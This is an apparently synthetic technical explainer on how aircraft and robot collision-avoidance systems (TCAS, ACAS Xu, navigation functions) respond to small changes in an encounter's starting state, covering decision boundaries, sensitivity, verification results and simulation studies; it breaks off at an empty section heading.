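# How robust autonomous collision avoidance is to changes in the starting state

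## What is an avoidance manoeuvre, and what does it start from?

A collision-avoidance system detects another vehicle on a converging path and either steers its own vehicle clear or tells the pilot how to. Large airliners have carried one since the 1990s, and engineers now build them for drones, cars, ships, mobile robots and spacecraft. All these systems calculate a manoeuvre from the starting state, which is the vehicles' positions, headings and speeds when the encounter begins. A system is robust to changes in that state to the extent that its manoeuvre remains safe, and of the kind its designers intended, when an encounter begins slightly differently from the ones they tried.

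Aircraft avoidance systems have been studied the longest. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review from Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes them as the last of three layers of protection. The design of routes and flight levels keeps most aircraft apart, air traffic controllers and pilots keeping a lookout prevent most of the remaining conflicts, and the avoidance system acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision.

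### One encounter

Two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, 19,250 feet (a little over three nautical miles) apart. One, the *ownship*, carries an avoidance system and flies at 200 feet per second. The other, the *intruder*, flies at 185 feet per second. If neither turns, they meet in 50 seconds. The *encounter* lasts from first detection until the two are clear of each other.

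The *starting state*, or initial condition, is what the system has to go on when the encounter begins. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, describes it with seven quantities, which Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out in full:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value in this encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | ρ | 19,250 ft |
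| Angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | θ | 0° |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | ψ | 180° |
| Ownship speed | v_own | 200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | v_int | 185 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | τ | 0 s |
| Previous advisory | a_prev | clear of conflict |

An *advisory* is the discrete command that the system issues, here once a second. ACAS Xu has five for horizontal avoidance: clear of conflict (do nothing), weak left and weak right (turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (turn at 3 degrees per second). If it issues weak left for 20 seconds and then clear of conflict, the ownship turns through 30 degrees, flies straight, and passes more than 4,000 feet from the intruder. The *manoeuvre pattern* is the sequence of advisories together with the shape of the path, in this case one turn command and one bend. Weak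 left, clear of conflict, then strong left would be a different pattern, even if the aircraft passed at the same distance.

A single run of this encounter is evidence about only one starting state. Proofs and test campaigns are claimed to cover a larger set of starting states, called the *initial set*. Bak and Tran's initial set contains the states in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just beyond the distance at which the system becomes active. The *operating domain* is the full range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the same system, it includes ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and every bearing and heading. An initial set can leave out encounters that the operating domain includes. For example, the encounter above begins well inside ten nautical miles, as could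 happen if the ownship's sensors detected the intruder late, so its starting state is not in Bak and Tran's initial set.

A claim about such a system can describe an open-loop property or a stronger, closed-loop property. An *open-loop property* concerns one output of the controller for given inputs, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is a turn." Evaluating the controller once is enough to check this for one state. A *closed-loop property* concerns the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the ownship's path and the new position changes the next advisory. For aircraft, the usual closed-loop property is the absence of a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), which Katz and colleagues define as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the head-on encounter, a left turn at second 1 satisfies the open-loop property,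 but so does a right turn at second 12 that undoes it, so satisfying the open-loop property does not guarantee the closed-loop one.

### How the main systems choose

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry worldwide, follows rules written by experts. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity and computes the time to their closest approach and the distance between them at that point. If these fall below set thresholds, it issues an advisory, which is always vertical. To choose the advisory, TCAS projects a climb and a descent, assuming in each case that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that would give more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives the required clearance. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one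 aircraft has it and about 62 when both have it and their pilots comply. It does worse when people don't act as the projection assumes. In 2002, over Überlingen, one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided.

ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, replaces the rules with a table. Its designers model the encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward or penalty for each step. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of possible collision to calculate the value of each action in each state, which is the immediate reward plus the average value of what follows if the best actions are taken from then on. The table stores these values, and in flight the system looks up the current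 state and issues the advisory with the best value.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write the backward step as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *Q* is the value of action *a* in state *s*, *R* the reward, *T* the probability of arriving in state *s′*, and γ a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. In ACAS X a collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one. The probabilities cover random accelerations by the intruder and a varying delay before the pilot responds. So the chosen advisory is the best on average over many possible continuations, weighed against the nuisance of alerting. As Julian and Kochenderfer point out, a proof of safety has to ask something stricter, namely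 whether an NMAC is possible at all, however improbable. A table can be optimal in the first sense and still contain starting states that fail in the second.

ACAS X does well on average. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, introduces the airliner version, ACAS Xa. It reports that in simulations the probability of an NMAC was about 20 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with the current version of TCAS, and that there were fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

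### The research networks

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu was too large for the computers that regulators had certified for aircraft. Even after its designers had reduced it by a factor of 180, it held 600 million numbers and filled more than 2 gigabytes, when the acceptable size was about 120 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce the table's values. A single network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long to evaluate as the table. They therefore used 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. The previous advisory and τ select the network, which takes the other five inputs and returns a score for each of the five possible advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of an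 NMAC was almost the same with the networks (1.451 in 10,000) as with the table (1.472 in 10,000).

*Reluplex* (2017), a paper on an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, used these 45 networks as its test case, and much of the verification literature since has used them too. Bak and Tran later found starting states from which the networks steer the ownship into a collision.

The networks compress an early prototype of the table, so none of this describes an actual product. The standard for the real equipment is *ED-275 Vol. I* (2020) from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation electronics. A second volume (EUROCAE, 2020) specifies the product's own algorithms for tracking intruders and resolving threats. A collision in the benchmark is therefore no evidence that a certified ACAS Xu would collide. Airliners don't fly with either version of ACAS Xu. An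 EU regulation on EUR-Lex (2025) requires large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry version 7.1 of the TCAS logic or ACAS Xa, and exempts unmanned aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) adds that in April 2025 no other member of the ACAS X family had approval for European airspace.

The networks may not closely match even the table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with ACAS Xu tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's advisory was clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent agreement for turns with their single large network. Compression error may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups seem to have used different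 tables. Julian and colleagues report 120 million grid points in all, while Boniol and colleagues count nearly 90 million for each of five previous advisories. Either way, a result about the networks needs a separate check before it can be applied to the tables.

Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer also released two open systems in its style, which they call notional. HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu, but fixes the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in the encounter above. Its 40 networks give the same advisory as its table in 97.9 per cent of states. VerticalCAS issues nine climb, descent and level-off advisories. It has one network for each previous advisory, and its networks agree with its table in 94.9 per cent of states. Anyone can rebuild both systems from decision process to table to network, so they are useful for experiments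 on starting states.

### Three kinds of unwanted outcome

The most obvious failure is a collision or, for aircraft, a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs involve actual contact. Analysts still count NMACs as failures because this lets them treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

A manoeuvre can also create a danger that was not there before. If the intruder's track in the head-on encounter is shifted 1,000 feet to the ownship's left and both aircraft fly straight, they pass 1,000 feet apart and need no manoeuvre. But a weak left turn that starts at second 30 and lasts until they pass brings them within 200 feet of each other. A count of NMACs does not distinguish this case from one in which the system failed to help. Telling them apart requires running the same starting state again with the system switched off.

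The third kind keeps the vehicles apart, but in a pattern nobody intended. Julian and colleagues measured two such patterns. In a reversal, the system changes the direction of its advisory, and in a split, it announces "clear of conflict" too early and has to alert again. Reversals occurred in 2.7 per cent of their simulated encounters with the table and 3.1 per cent with the final networks, while splits occurred in 9.7 and 8.0 per cent. Similarly, a ground robot may stop for an obstacle it could have driven round and never reach its destination.

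Unintended patterns can become dangerous. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed VerticalCAS with a pilot who responds three seconds late. When the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory and climbs through the intruder's altitude. The ownship is now the higher aircraft, so the system advises a climb, and the pilot may again respond too late. With this delay, their analysis could no longer rule out a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

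### When a different manoeuvre is a fault

In the original head-on encounter, the system may turn left if the intruder is 50 feet to one side and right if it is 50 feet to the other. Both turns can leave thousands of feet between the aircraft, in which case the difference is not a fault. Boniol and colleagues observe that the advisories in the table tend to form contiguous regions, and two states on either side of a region's edge get different advisories however close they are. A state is therefore not defective just because it is close to an edge. To measure how near such edges lie, *Reluplex* took five arbitrary states and looked for the largest δ for which one network's advisory stays the same when all inputs can change at once, each by at most δ. For one state the limit lay between 0.025 and 0.05, while for another the advisory had not changed even at 0.1. *Reluplex* concludes that acceptable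 thresholds have to be set state by state.

The difference between the two manoeuvres is a fault when at least one of them leads to a collision, creates a danger that flying straight would have avoided, or follows a pattern that the designers would reject. Following the encounter to its end shows whether either of the first two has happened. The third depends on what the designers wanted, which is sometimes unclear until someone finds a counterexample (a specific state that breaks the property).

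*Reluplex* reports one failure of each sort. The first property required that clear of conflict never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but *Reluplex* judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The second property required that, when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the network output either weak left again or clear of conflict. This also failed, but here the network disagreed with the table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues later confirmed that the table satisfies the second property.

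Boniol and colleagues also found the reverse case. *Reluplex* had proved on one network that a nearby intruder approaching from the left always produces a strong right turn. In the tables, this fails for two of the five previous advisories, weak right and strong right. They leave open whether the table or the written property should count as the reference. An open-loop property can thus misdescribe the design it is supposed to check, so a violation is a reason to follow the encounter through before calling it a fault.

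## Why can nearly identical encounters lead to different manoeuvres?

Two encounters that start almost alike can diverge in two ways. The small difference between them can grow smoothly while the advisories remain the same in both encounters. It can also put the encounters on opposite sides of a *decision boundary*, the set of states at which the system's preferred advisory changes, so that the ownship climbs in one and descends in the other. Engineers can calculate the rate of smooth growth, but the sudden divergence at a decision boundary has no such rate, because halving the difference between the starting states does not halve the difference between the outcomes.

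### Smooth growth

Suppose first that the advisories and their timing stay the same. The vehicles' motion then follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, t), in which x contains the positions, headings and speeds. The *flow map* φ_t takes a starting state x₀ to the state that the encounter has reached t seconds later. Its derivative with respect to the start is a matrix, S(t) = ∂φ_t(x₀)/∂x₀. Multiplying a small initial difference by S(t) gives, to a good approximation, the difference at time t. The matrix begins as the identity and obeys

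$$\frac{dS}{dt} = Df(\varphi_t(x_0), t)\, S(t), \qquad S(0) = I$$

where *Df* contains the partial derivatives of f with respect to the state, taken along the path.

The equation is easy to solve for the ownship in the earlier head-on encounter, which flies at 200 feet per second for 50 seconds. An initial position error of 10 feet stays at 10 feet, while the effects of speed and heading errors grow in proportion to time. A speed error of 1 foot per second puts the ownship 50 feet off by the end. A heading error of one degree rotates the whole path about its starting point, which moves the ownship about 175 feet sideways after 10,000 feet of flight.

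A general bound requires less knowledge of the path. If f differs between any two states by at most L times the distance between them, then

$$\|\varphi_t(x_0) - \varphi_t(y_0)\| \le e^{Lt}\, \|x_0 - y_0\|$$

The bound is exponential, but the actual growth may be much slower. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* measures the actual growth over a chosen period T:

$$\lambda_T(x_0) = \frac{1}{T} \ln \|S(T)\|$$

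Here ‖S(T)‖ is the largest factor by which any small initial difference has grown by time T, so λ is the average exponential growth rate of the fastest-growing difference.

Both the bound and the exponent depend on how differences in heading are weighted against differences in position. If one radian of heading counts as much as 10,000 feet of position, then at constant speed L is 200/10,000, or 0.02 per second. After 50 seconds, the bound allows differences to grow 2.7 times, while the largest actual growth is 1.6 times and the exponent is 0.0096 per second. After 500 seconds, the bound allows growth of 22,000 times, while the largest actual growth is about 10 times and the exponent is 0.0046 per second. An exponent that keeps falling towards zero as the period lengthens indicates that growth is slower than exponential. The looseness of the bound is a practical problem for proofs that rely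 on it.

Sustained exponential growth needs feedback that pushes neighbouring paths apart. A smooth avoidance rule can provide this by moving the ownship away from the intruder's altitude at a rate proportional to the current vertical offset h, so that dh/dt = kh. The offset then grows as e^{kt}, with the same exponent k over any period. To turn 10 feet into 400 feet within 25 seconds, k has to be about 0.15 per second. With the same k and time, an offset of 1 foot grows to only 40 feet, and an offset of exactly zero never grows. The zero-offset case is an example of a limit that applies to every continuous rule.

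The derivative can also serve as a design tool. Xausa (2015), in *Verification of Collision Avoidance Systems using Optimal Control and Sensitivity Analysis*, studied cars that brake or steer to avoid an obstacle. The dissertation uses sensitivity analysis to predict how sensor errors in the initial data change an avoidance path, and to estimate the largest sensor error for which a given path remains safe. However, a derivative describes only neighbouring encounters in which the sequence of commands stays the same.

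### Jumps

An idealised aircraft responds smoothly between changes of advisory. Limits on its climb or turn rate put kinks in the response, but no jumps. Abrupt differences therefore arise where the sequence of advisories changes.

The choice between a climb and a descent in TCAS is a simple case. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other, 25 seconds from their closest approach. TCAS compares a projected climb with a projected descent. According to Katz and colleagues, both projections have a five-second pilot delay followed by a constant vertical acceleration. If that acceleration is a quarter of gravity and the aircraft then holds 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having moved 39 feet vertically. It moves another 422 feet in the remaining 16.9 seconds, for a total of about 460 feet by closest approach. Changing the assumed acceleration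 makes little difference, since 0.15 g would give 435 feet and 0.35 g would give 472.

If the intruder is 10 feet above the ownship, descending produces a separation of about 470 feet and climbing about 450, so TCAS selects a descent. If the intruder is 10 feet below, the figures are reversed and TCAS selects a climb. Both manoeuvres exceed the 400 feet of separation required in Katz and colleagues' example, but the ownship's final altitude differs by about 920 feet between two encounters that started only 20 feet apart. The difference would still be about 920 feet if the intruder started 1 foot above or below, making the starting states only 2 feet apart, and S(t) does not exist at the boundary between the two choices.

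ACAS X can switch abruptly between advisories even though the value it calculates for each one varies gradually with the measurements. The values vary gradually because the system interpolates between the entries of its table and, to account for imperfect sensors, averages over a set of states in which the aircraft might be. But it issues the advisory with the highest value, so a small change in the measurements can change the advisory when the top two values are close. In the 45 ACAS Xu research networks, the scores themselves can also jump, because a small change in the time until loss of vertical separation can bring a different network into use.

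Two encounters that begin with the same advisory can also end up on opposite sides of a boundary much later. If one path crosses the edge of a region where the system strengthens its advisory, and a neighbouring path passes just outside, only the first pilot gets the stronger command. The update cycle adds smaller differences, because two aircraft that reach the alerting threshold just before and just after an update receive their advisories one second apart, or 25 feet of altitude at 1,500 feet per minute.

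### Waiting for the difference to grow

ACAS X can postpone the choice between climbing and descending. Katz and colleagues show the optimal policy for a simplified version with three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude and some time remains, the best action is no advisory. The intruder may drift up or down, so an early choice could be wrong and require an undesirable reversal. A few seconds later, it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below.

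In the TCAS example, each second of waiting reduces the distance the ownship moves by 25 feet, so an advisory issued at 20 seconds instead of 25 would move it about 335 feet instead of 460. Waiting also replaces the single boundary between climbing and descending with two, one between climbing and waiting and another between waiting and descending. Encounters that begin in the waiting region can still end in opposite manoeuvres, but by then the intruder's movement has usually made the encounters different enough to justify this.

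In the full system the waiting region appears to be small. In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, van Beek (2021) ran both airliner systems in CAVEAT, a simulator developed by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR with EUROCONTROL and the company Everis. A plot from the development phase of ACAS Xa shows a waiting region that lasts until about 20 seconds before closest approach. Van Beek's plots, reconstructed from simulations, show only a small indentation at around 35 seconds, but they sample altitude in steps of 50 feet, which is too coarse to show a narrow region well. The thesis also includes a head-on encounter at 36,000 feet with a vertical offset of only 14 feet, where any such region should have an effect. TCAS issued its first advisories about 34 seconds before closest approach, and ACAS Xa issued its first only about two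 seconds later.

### Ties

The climb-or-descend boundary is an example of a *dispersal surface*, a set of states from which two different manoeuvres are equally good. Such surfaces are common in optimal avoidance. The concept comes from the theory of *differential games*, which Rufus Isaacs founded. In these games, two players, such as a pursuer and an evader, steer a common state and want opposite outcomes. The *value* of a state is the outcome when both play as well as possible.

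The TCAS example has the same structure, with the simplification that the intruder doesn't manoeuvre. Let h be the intruder's height above the ownship and D the 460 feet that the ownship can move. A descent gives a separation of D + h and a climb gives D − h. The best achievable separation is

$$V(h) = \max(D + h,\; D - h) = D + |h|$$

This function is continuous but has a kink at h = 0, where the best manoeuvre switches from one direction to the other. *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (2019) finds the same behaviour when several pursuers chase several evaders. Two ways of assigning pursuers to evaders can be equally good, and on the surface of states where this happens, the value is continuous but not continuously differentiable. Once the players choose one assignment, the state moves off this surface and the two assignments are no longer equally good.

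When climbing and descending would give nearly equal separation, a small change in the starting state can reverse the manoeuvre but has little effect on the resulting separation. If a sensor error makes TCAS choose the wrong direction when the intruder is 10 feet above, the aircraft lose only 20 feet of separation out of 470. The choice becomes dangerous near such a tie when something outside the calculation goes wrong, such as the pilot responding late or the intruder moving in the same direction.

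*An Optimal Bearing-Only-Information Strategy for Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) identifies a *barrier* in a differential game between an aircraft and a moving hazard. This boundary separates the starting states that lead to a miss distance below a chosen limit from those that lead to one above it. A barrier is more serious than a dispersal surface, where the best manoeuvre changes, because crossing it determines whether even the best manoeuvre can keep the miss distance above the limit.

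A tie between actions can also result in no manoeuvre. When there are two intruders, ACAS X scores each action by the worse of its two outcomes and picks the action with the best score. Katz and colleagues describe a case in which the intruders are equally far from the ownship, one on its left and one on its right. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system issues no manoeuvre. If the intruder on the left is farther away, the system turns the ownship left.

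### The previous advisory as memory

Where a decision boundary lies can depend on what the system has already done. ACAS X penalises reversals, so after advising a climb, it switches to a descent only if the descent is better than the climb by more than the penalty.

Suppose a system with a reversal penalty handles the same two TCAS-like encounters, with the intruder 10 feet above the ownship in the first and 10 feet below in the second. It advises a descent in the first and a climb in the second. In each encounter, before the pilot reacts, the intruder drifts to exactly the ownship's altitude and levels off, so the positions and speeds in the two encounters become identical. The advisories remain opposite because neither direction is enough of an improvement over the other to justify a reversal.

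This memory prevents the system from switching back and forth when noisy measurements repeatedly move the state across a boundary. The drawback is that an initial difference still affects the manoeuvre after the difference has disappeared.

### When both vehicles react

In the TCAS example, the intruder flew straight on. If both aircraft instead climb in the same way, each gains 460 feet and they are still 10 feet apart.

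Kish (2016), in *Oscillations in two-person avoidance control*, examines how two people who meet in a corridor can keep stepping to the same side. The corridor has two lanes, at y = h and y = −h, and both walkers start in the same one. At fixed intervals, each walker averages the sideways distance between them over the last interval and switches lanes if the average is below a collision radius R. The interval is α_A for the faster walker and α_B for the slower.

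If the delays are equal, both walkers switch at the same moments and stay in each other's way until they collide. If they differ, the faster walker is alone in the other lane for a while before the slower one reviews the situation. That time grows by α_B − α_A in each round, until the slower walker's average is large enough to make another sidestep unnecessary. The slower walker follows the faster one's *n*th sidestep only while

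$$n < \frac{R}{2h} \cdot \frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_B - \alpha_A}$$

With R = 0.5, h = 1 and delays of 100 and 88, the bound is 2.08, so the slower walker follows twice. By Kish's simple count, the faster walker's third sidestep then separates them. Working through the reviews one at a time gives a different result. By the third review, the walkers are in the same lane again, but they have been apart for part of the interval. The faster walker's average is 0.55, so the faster walker stays, and the slower one's third sidestep separates them at time 300. Kish gives a condition meant to exclude such cases, but these delays satisfy it as printed, so its inequality is probably reversed.

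Changing the shorter reaction delay from 88 to 87 lowers the bound to 1.92. The walkers then separate at time 174, after three sidesteps in total instead of five. Here the reaction delay, which is separate from the walkers' positions and speeds, determines how long the manoeuvre lasts.

Kish also considers a corridor with three lanes, in which both walkers start in the middle and choose a side at random. Half the time they choose different sides, which breaks the symmetry that equal delays preserve. Otherwise they return to the middle and try again, so the probability that they are still oscillating after n rounds is 0.5ⁿ.

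In this toy model, the walkers change lanes instantly and have no other way to avoid each other. Kish suggests that autonomous vehicles and aircraft could fall into similar oscillations, but the model provides no evidence of how often this would happen. In the model, as in a real corridor, either walker can end the oscillation by stopping or by saying which way to go.

Aircraft systems coordinate their manoeuvres by communicating. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS and ACAS X make the aircraft with the lower transponder address the leader. The leader chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft must choose a compatible advisory. The address doesn't depend on the geometry, so it settles the order of choice even when the two aircraft are in symmetrical positions. Compatibility is straightforward for vertical manoeuvres, where one aircraft goes up and the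 other down. For horizontal manoeuvres, it depends on the encounter. Aircraft that meet head-on should turn in the same direction, such as both to their own right, while an overtaking aircraft and the one ahead should turn in opposite directions. When the paths cross, the best combination is less clear, and ACAS Xu uses a separate table to find it.

Coordination still depends on timing. In van Beek's standard error-free runs, the two aircraft's systems update half a second apart. In the head-on encounter, TCAS told one aircraft to descend and, half a second later, told the other to climb. When van Beek made the systems update simultaneously, TCAS told both aircraft to descend and reversed one of them a second later, probably because each system chose before the other's message arrived. The aircraft still passed with 861 feet of vertical separation, so the reversal was not dangerous in this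 case. But a test might not record the half-second offset as part of the starting state, even though removing it changed the manoeuvres.

### Measurements on TCAS and ACAS Xa

CAVEAT can measure how often small differences change the manoeuvre in complete airliner systems. Van Beek defined 57 encounters at altitudes of 7,500, 15,000 and 36,000 feet. In some, both aircraft fly level at almost the same altitude and meet at various angles. In others, they fly level 100 to 900 feet apart vertically, or one climbs or descends and levels off just before they meet. Both aircraft always carry the same system. Van Beek simulated each encounter once without errors and 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot delays. In the random runs, pilots followed an advisory 80 per cent of the time.

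The random runs do not vary the true starting positions, but errors in the measured altitude act like changes in the starting state because they change the state from which the system calculates the manoeuvre. The effect is clearest in encounters with a vertical offset of 14 feet. Without errors, the higher aircraft climbed and the lower one descended, so they never crossed in altitude. With errors, the first advisory in the head-on encounter at 36,000 feet was a climb in about half the runs and a descent in the other half, for both systems. Across all encounters of this type, the aircraft crossed in more than 40 per cent of runs.

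A short calculation accounts for almost all of these crossings. CAVEAT gives each altimeter a random bias, whose typical size increases with altitude. If the two biases are independent and follow a normal distribution, it is easy to work out how often they make the lower aircraft appear to be the higher one:

| Altitude of encounter | Standard deviation of each altimeter's bias | Calculated chance that the 14-foot offset appears reversed | Crossings in the simulations |
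|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 ft | about 50 ft | 42.2% | 41–42% |
| 15,000 ft | 58 ft | 43.2% | 42–43.5% |
| 36,000 ft | about 88 ft | 45.5% | 44–45% |

The agreement between TCAS and ACAS Xa suggests that their internal differences hardly matter here. Both systems have a boundary at zero relative altitude, and the altimeter readings determine which side of it an encounter appears to start on.

The final separations also look like the result of jumps, because they form clusters. If small errors only grew smoothly, the separations would probably spread around a single typical value. At 36,000 feet with ACAS Xa, for example, one cluster is near 630 feet and a larger one is near 1,200 feet. Van Beek traces the clusters to when the system tells the pilot to level off. Some aircraft receive that advisory earlier than the rest, so they stop climbing or descending sooner.

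Another boundary separates encounters in which the system intervenes from those in which it leaves the flight paths alone. At 7,500 feet and without errors, the system increased the vertical separation of aircraft that would have passed 300 feet apart to slightly more than 625 feet. It did not intervene when aircraft would have passed 400 feet apart, so they stayed 400 feet apart and ended up closer together than the first pair, although neither result was unsafe.

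Some of the boundaries differ between the two systems. When the aircraft were 400 feet apart at an altitude of 15,000 feet, TCAS advised the higher one to climb in about 51 per cent of the random runs. In almost all the others, it advised only "do not descend", which requires no change of path. ACAS Xa advised a climb in nearly every run. This starting state is therefore close to a boundary for TCAS but well away from one for ACAS Xa. A list of sensitive starting states for one system cannot be reused for another without checking.

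Encounters in which one aircraft levels off produced the largest variety of manoeuvres. In one, at 36,000 feet, the lower aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute and levels off 14 feet below the other. With TCAS, the upper aircraft received the same sequence of advisories as in the error-free run in only 2 per cent of the random runs, compared with almost 40 per cent with ACAS Xa. A single error-free simulation would therefore have been a poor guide to the manoeuvre pattern for either system, especially TCAS.

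The flight plan also had a strong effect. In this encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude in about 49 per cent of runs with TCAS and 92 per cent with ACAS Xa. When van Beek let the climbing aircraft continue through the other's altitude instead of levelling off, the share of runs the thesis counts as crossings fell almost to zero. The systems had to issue advisories before or during the level-off, when the aircraft's vertical speed was a poor guide to its future path. Two encounters can therefore require different manoeuvres even if they look alike when the system first has to choose one.

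Most of these differences were harmless. Without errors, neither system allowed an NMAC. With errors, NMACs occurred in 0 to 2.5 per cent of runs, depending on the encounter. Van Beek chose the encounters to explore the systems' behaviour, not to represent how often each one occurs, so these figures are not collision rates for real traffic. In a few encounters, the system created the danger. These had an original vertical separation of 200 or 300 feet and would have been safe with no advisory, but they ended in an NMAC.

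To find out which errors mattered most, van Beek doubled them one at a time in the head-on encounter. Doubling the typical altimeter bias multiplied the probability of an NMAC by 1.9 to 3.1 for TCAS and by 2 to 4 for ACAS Xa. (The thesis describes the response of ACAS Xa as nearly linear, but its formula gives a fourfold increase at the two lower altitudes.) Doubling the rapid fluctuations in measured altitude had little effect, presumably because they average out, whereas a bias lasts for the whole encounter. Doubling the pilots' average reaction delay or their chance of ignoring the first advisory also increased the risk substantially, generally more for ACAS Xa. In the original runs, ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs than TCAS in most encounters, but it relied more on accurate altimeters and responsive pilots.

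## Can an avoidance rule be free of sensitive starting states?

The smooth rule that moves the ownship away from the intruder's altitude fails from one starting state, an offset of exactly zero. A different formula would not fix this, because no continuous rule that depends only on a vehicle's current position can steer it around an obstacle to a target from every start. A rule with memory can reach the target from every start, but it still sends the vehicle around opposite sides of the obstacle from some pairs of almost identical starts.

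### The loop argument

A robot moves in a plane with one round obstacle and a target. Its rule assigns a velocity u to each position x, so that dx/dt = u(x). Suppose the rule never drives the robot into the obstacle, nearby starts give nearby paths, and the robot settles at the target from every start.

Now imagine a ring of starting points round the obstacle, and let every point move according to the rule. The ring stretches and bends, but it stays in one piece because neighbouring points remain neighbours over any fixed time. Eventually the whole ring lies inside a small disc around the target, so it no longer surrounds the obstacle. The *winding number* counts how many times a loop goes round the obstacle:

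$$W = \frac{1}{2\pi} \oint d\varphi$$

where φ is the direction from the obstacle's centre to a point on the loop. W is always a whole number, so it cannot change while the loop moves continuously without touching the obstacle. Yet the ring starts with W = 1 and ends with W = 0, which means that the three suppositions contradict each other.

If the rule is safe and continuous, every ring around the obstacle therefore includes at least one starting point from which the robot never settles at the target, so such points exist at every distance from the obstacle. The same is true for a ball-shaped obstacle in three dimensions, with a closed surface in place of the ring.

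### Navigation functions

A continuous rule can still succeed from almost every start. In *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, Koditschek and Rimon (1990) constructed such rules from a *navigation function*, which assigns a height to each position. The robot always moves downhill. The height has its only minimum at the target and reaches the same maximum on the edge of every obstacle and on the outer wall of the workspace. The function must also be smooth, and the points where its slope is zero must be isolated.

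For round obstacles in a round workspace, Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, had already given a formula, which simplifies to

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\|x - x_d\|^2}{\left(\|x - x_d\|^{2k} + \beta(x)\right)^{1/k}}$$

Here x_d is the target, and β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor is zero on its boundary and positive in the free space, so φ is 0 at the target and 1 on every boundary. If k is too small, φ may have extra local minima where the robot gets stuck. Rimon and Koditschek proved that there are none above some value of k. Raising k moves the other points where φ is flat towards the obstacles' edges, where φ decreases to the side.

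One level point always remains behind the obstacle. Every closed route round a single obstacle has a highest point, and the route whose highest point is lowest crosses a pass between the obstacle's edge and the outer wall. The top of the pass is a *saddle point*, where the ground rises towards the obstacle and the wall but falls to the left and right. Robots that start on one particular curve run down into the pass and stop there, while all others go round one side of the obstacle or the other. Wang and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, note that each obstacle has at least one saddle point, so a cluttered workspace contains many such curves.

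### Delay near the bad starts

A robot that starts close to one of these curves does reach the target, but late. Cheniouni, Berkane and Tayebi (2024), in *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation*, describe a continuous rule for which the delay is easy to calculate. When the robot has a clear view of the target, it drives straight there at a speed of γ times the remaining distance. In the obstacle's shadow, the rule subtracts a velocity directed at the obstacle's centre, and what is left points along a tangent to the obstacle. The robot's speed in the shadow then works out as

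$$v = \frac{\gamma\, a\, y}{r}$$

where a is the distance from the target to the obstacle's centre, r the obstacle's radius, and y the robot's distance from the straight line through the target and the centre. On that line y is zero, so the robot stands still. This rule has a whole line of resting points in place of a single saddle.

Let the target be 10 metres from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 2 metres, let the robot start 5 metres behind the centre, and let γ be 0.5 per second. The tangent takes the robot 0.4 metres sideways for each metre of travel, so the sideways offset obeys dy/dt = λy with λ = 1 per second. Its solution is

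$$y(t) = y_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{y}{y_0}$$

An offset of 1 millimetre takes 6.9 seconds to grow to 1 metre, and an offset of 1 micrometre takes 13.8 seconds. With a starting offset of 1 millimetre, the robot sets off at 2.5 millimetres per second, whereas with a clear view from the same distance it would drive at 7.5 metres per second.

### Does a set of zero area matter?

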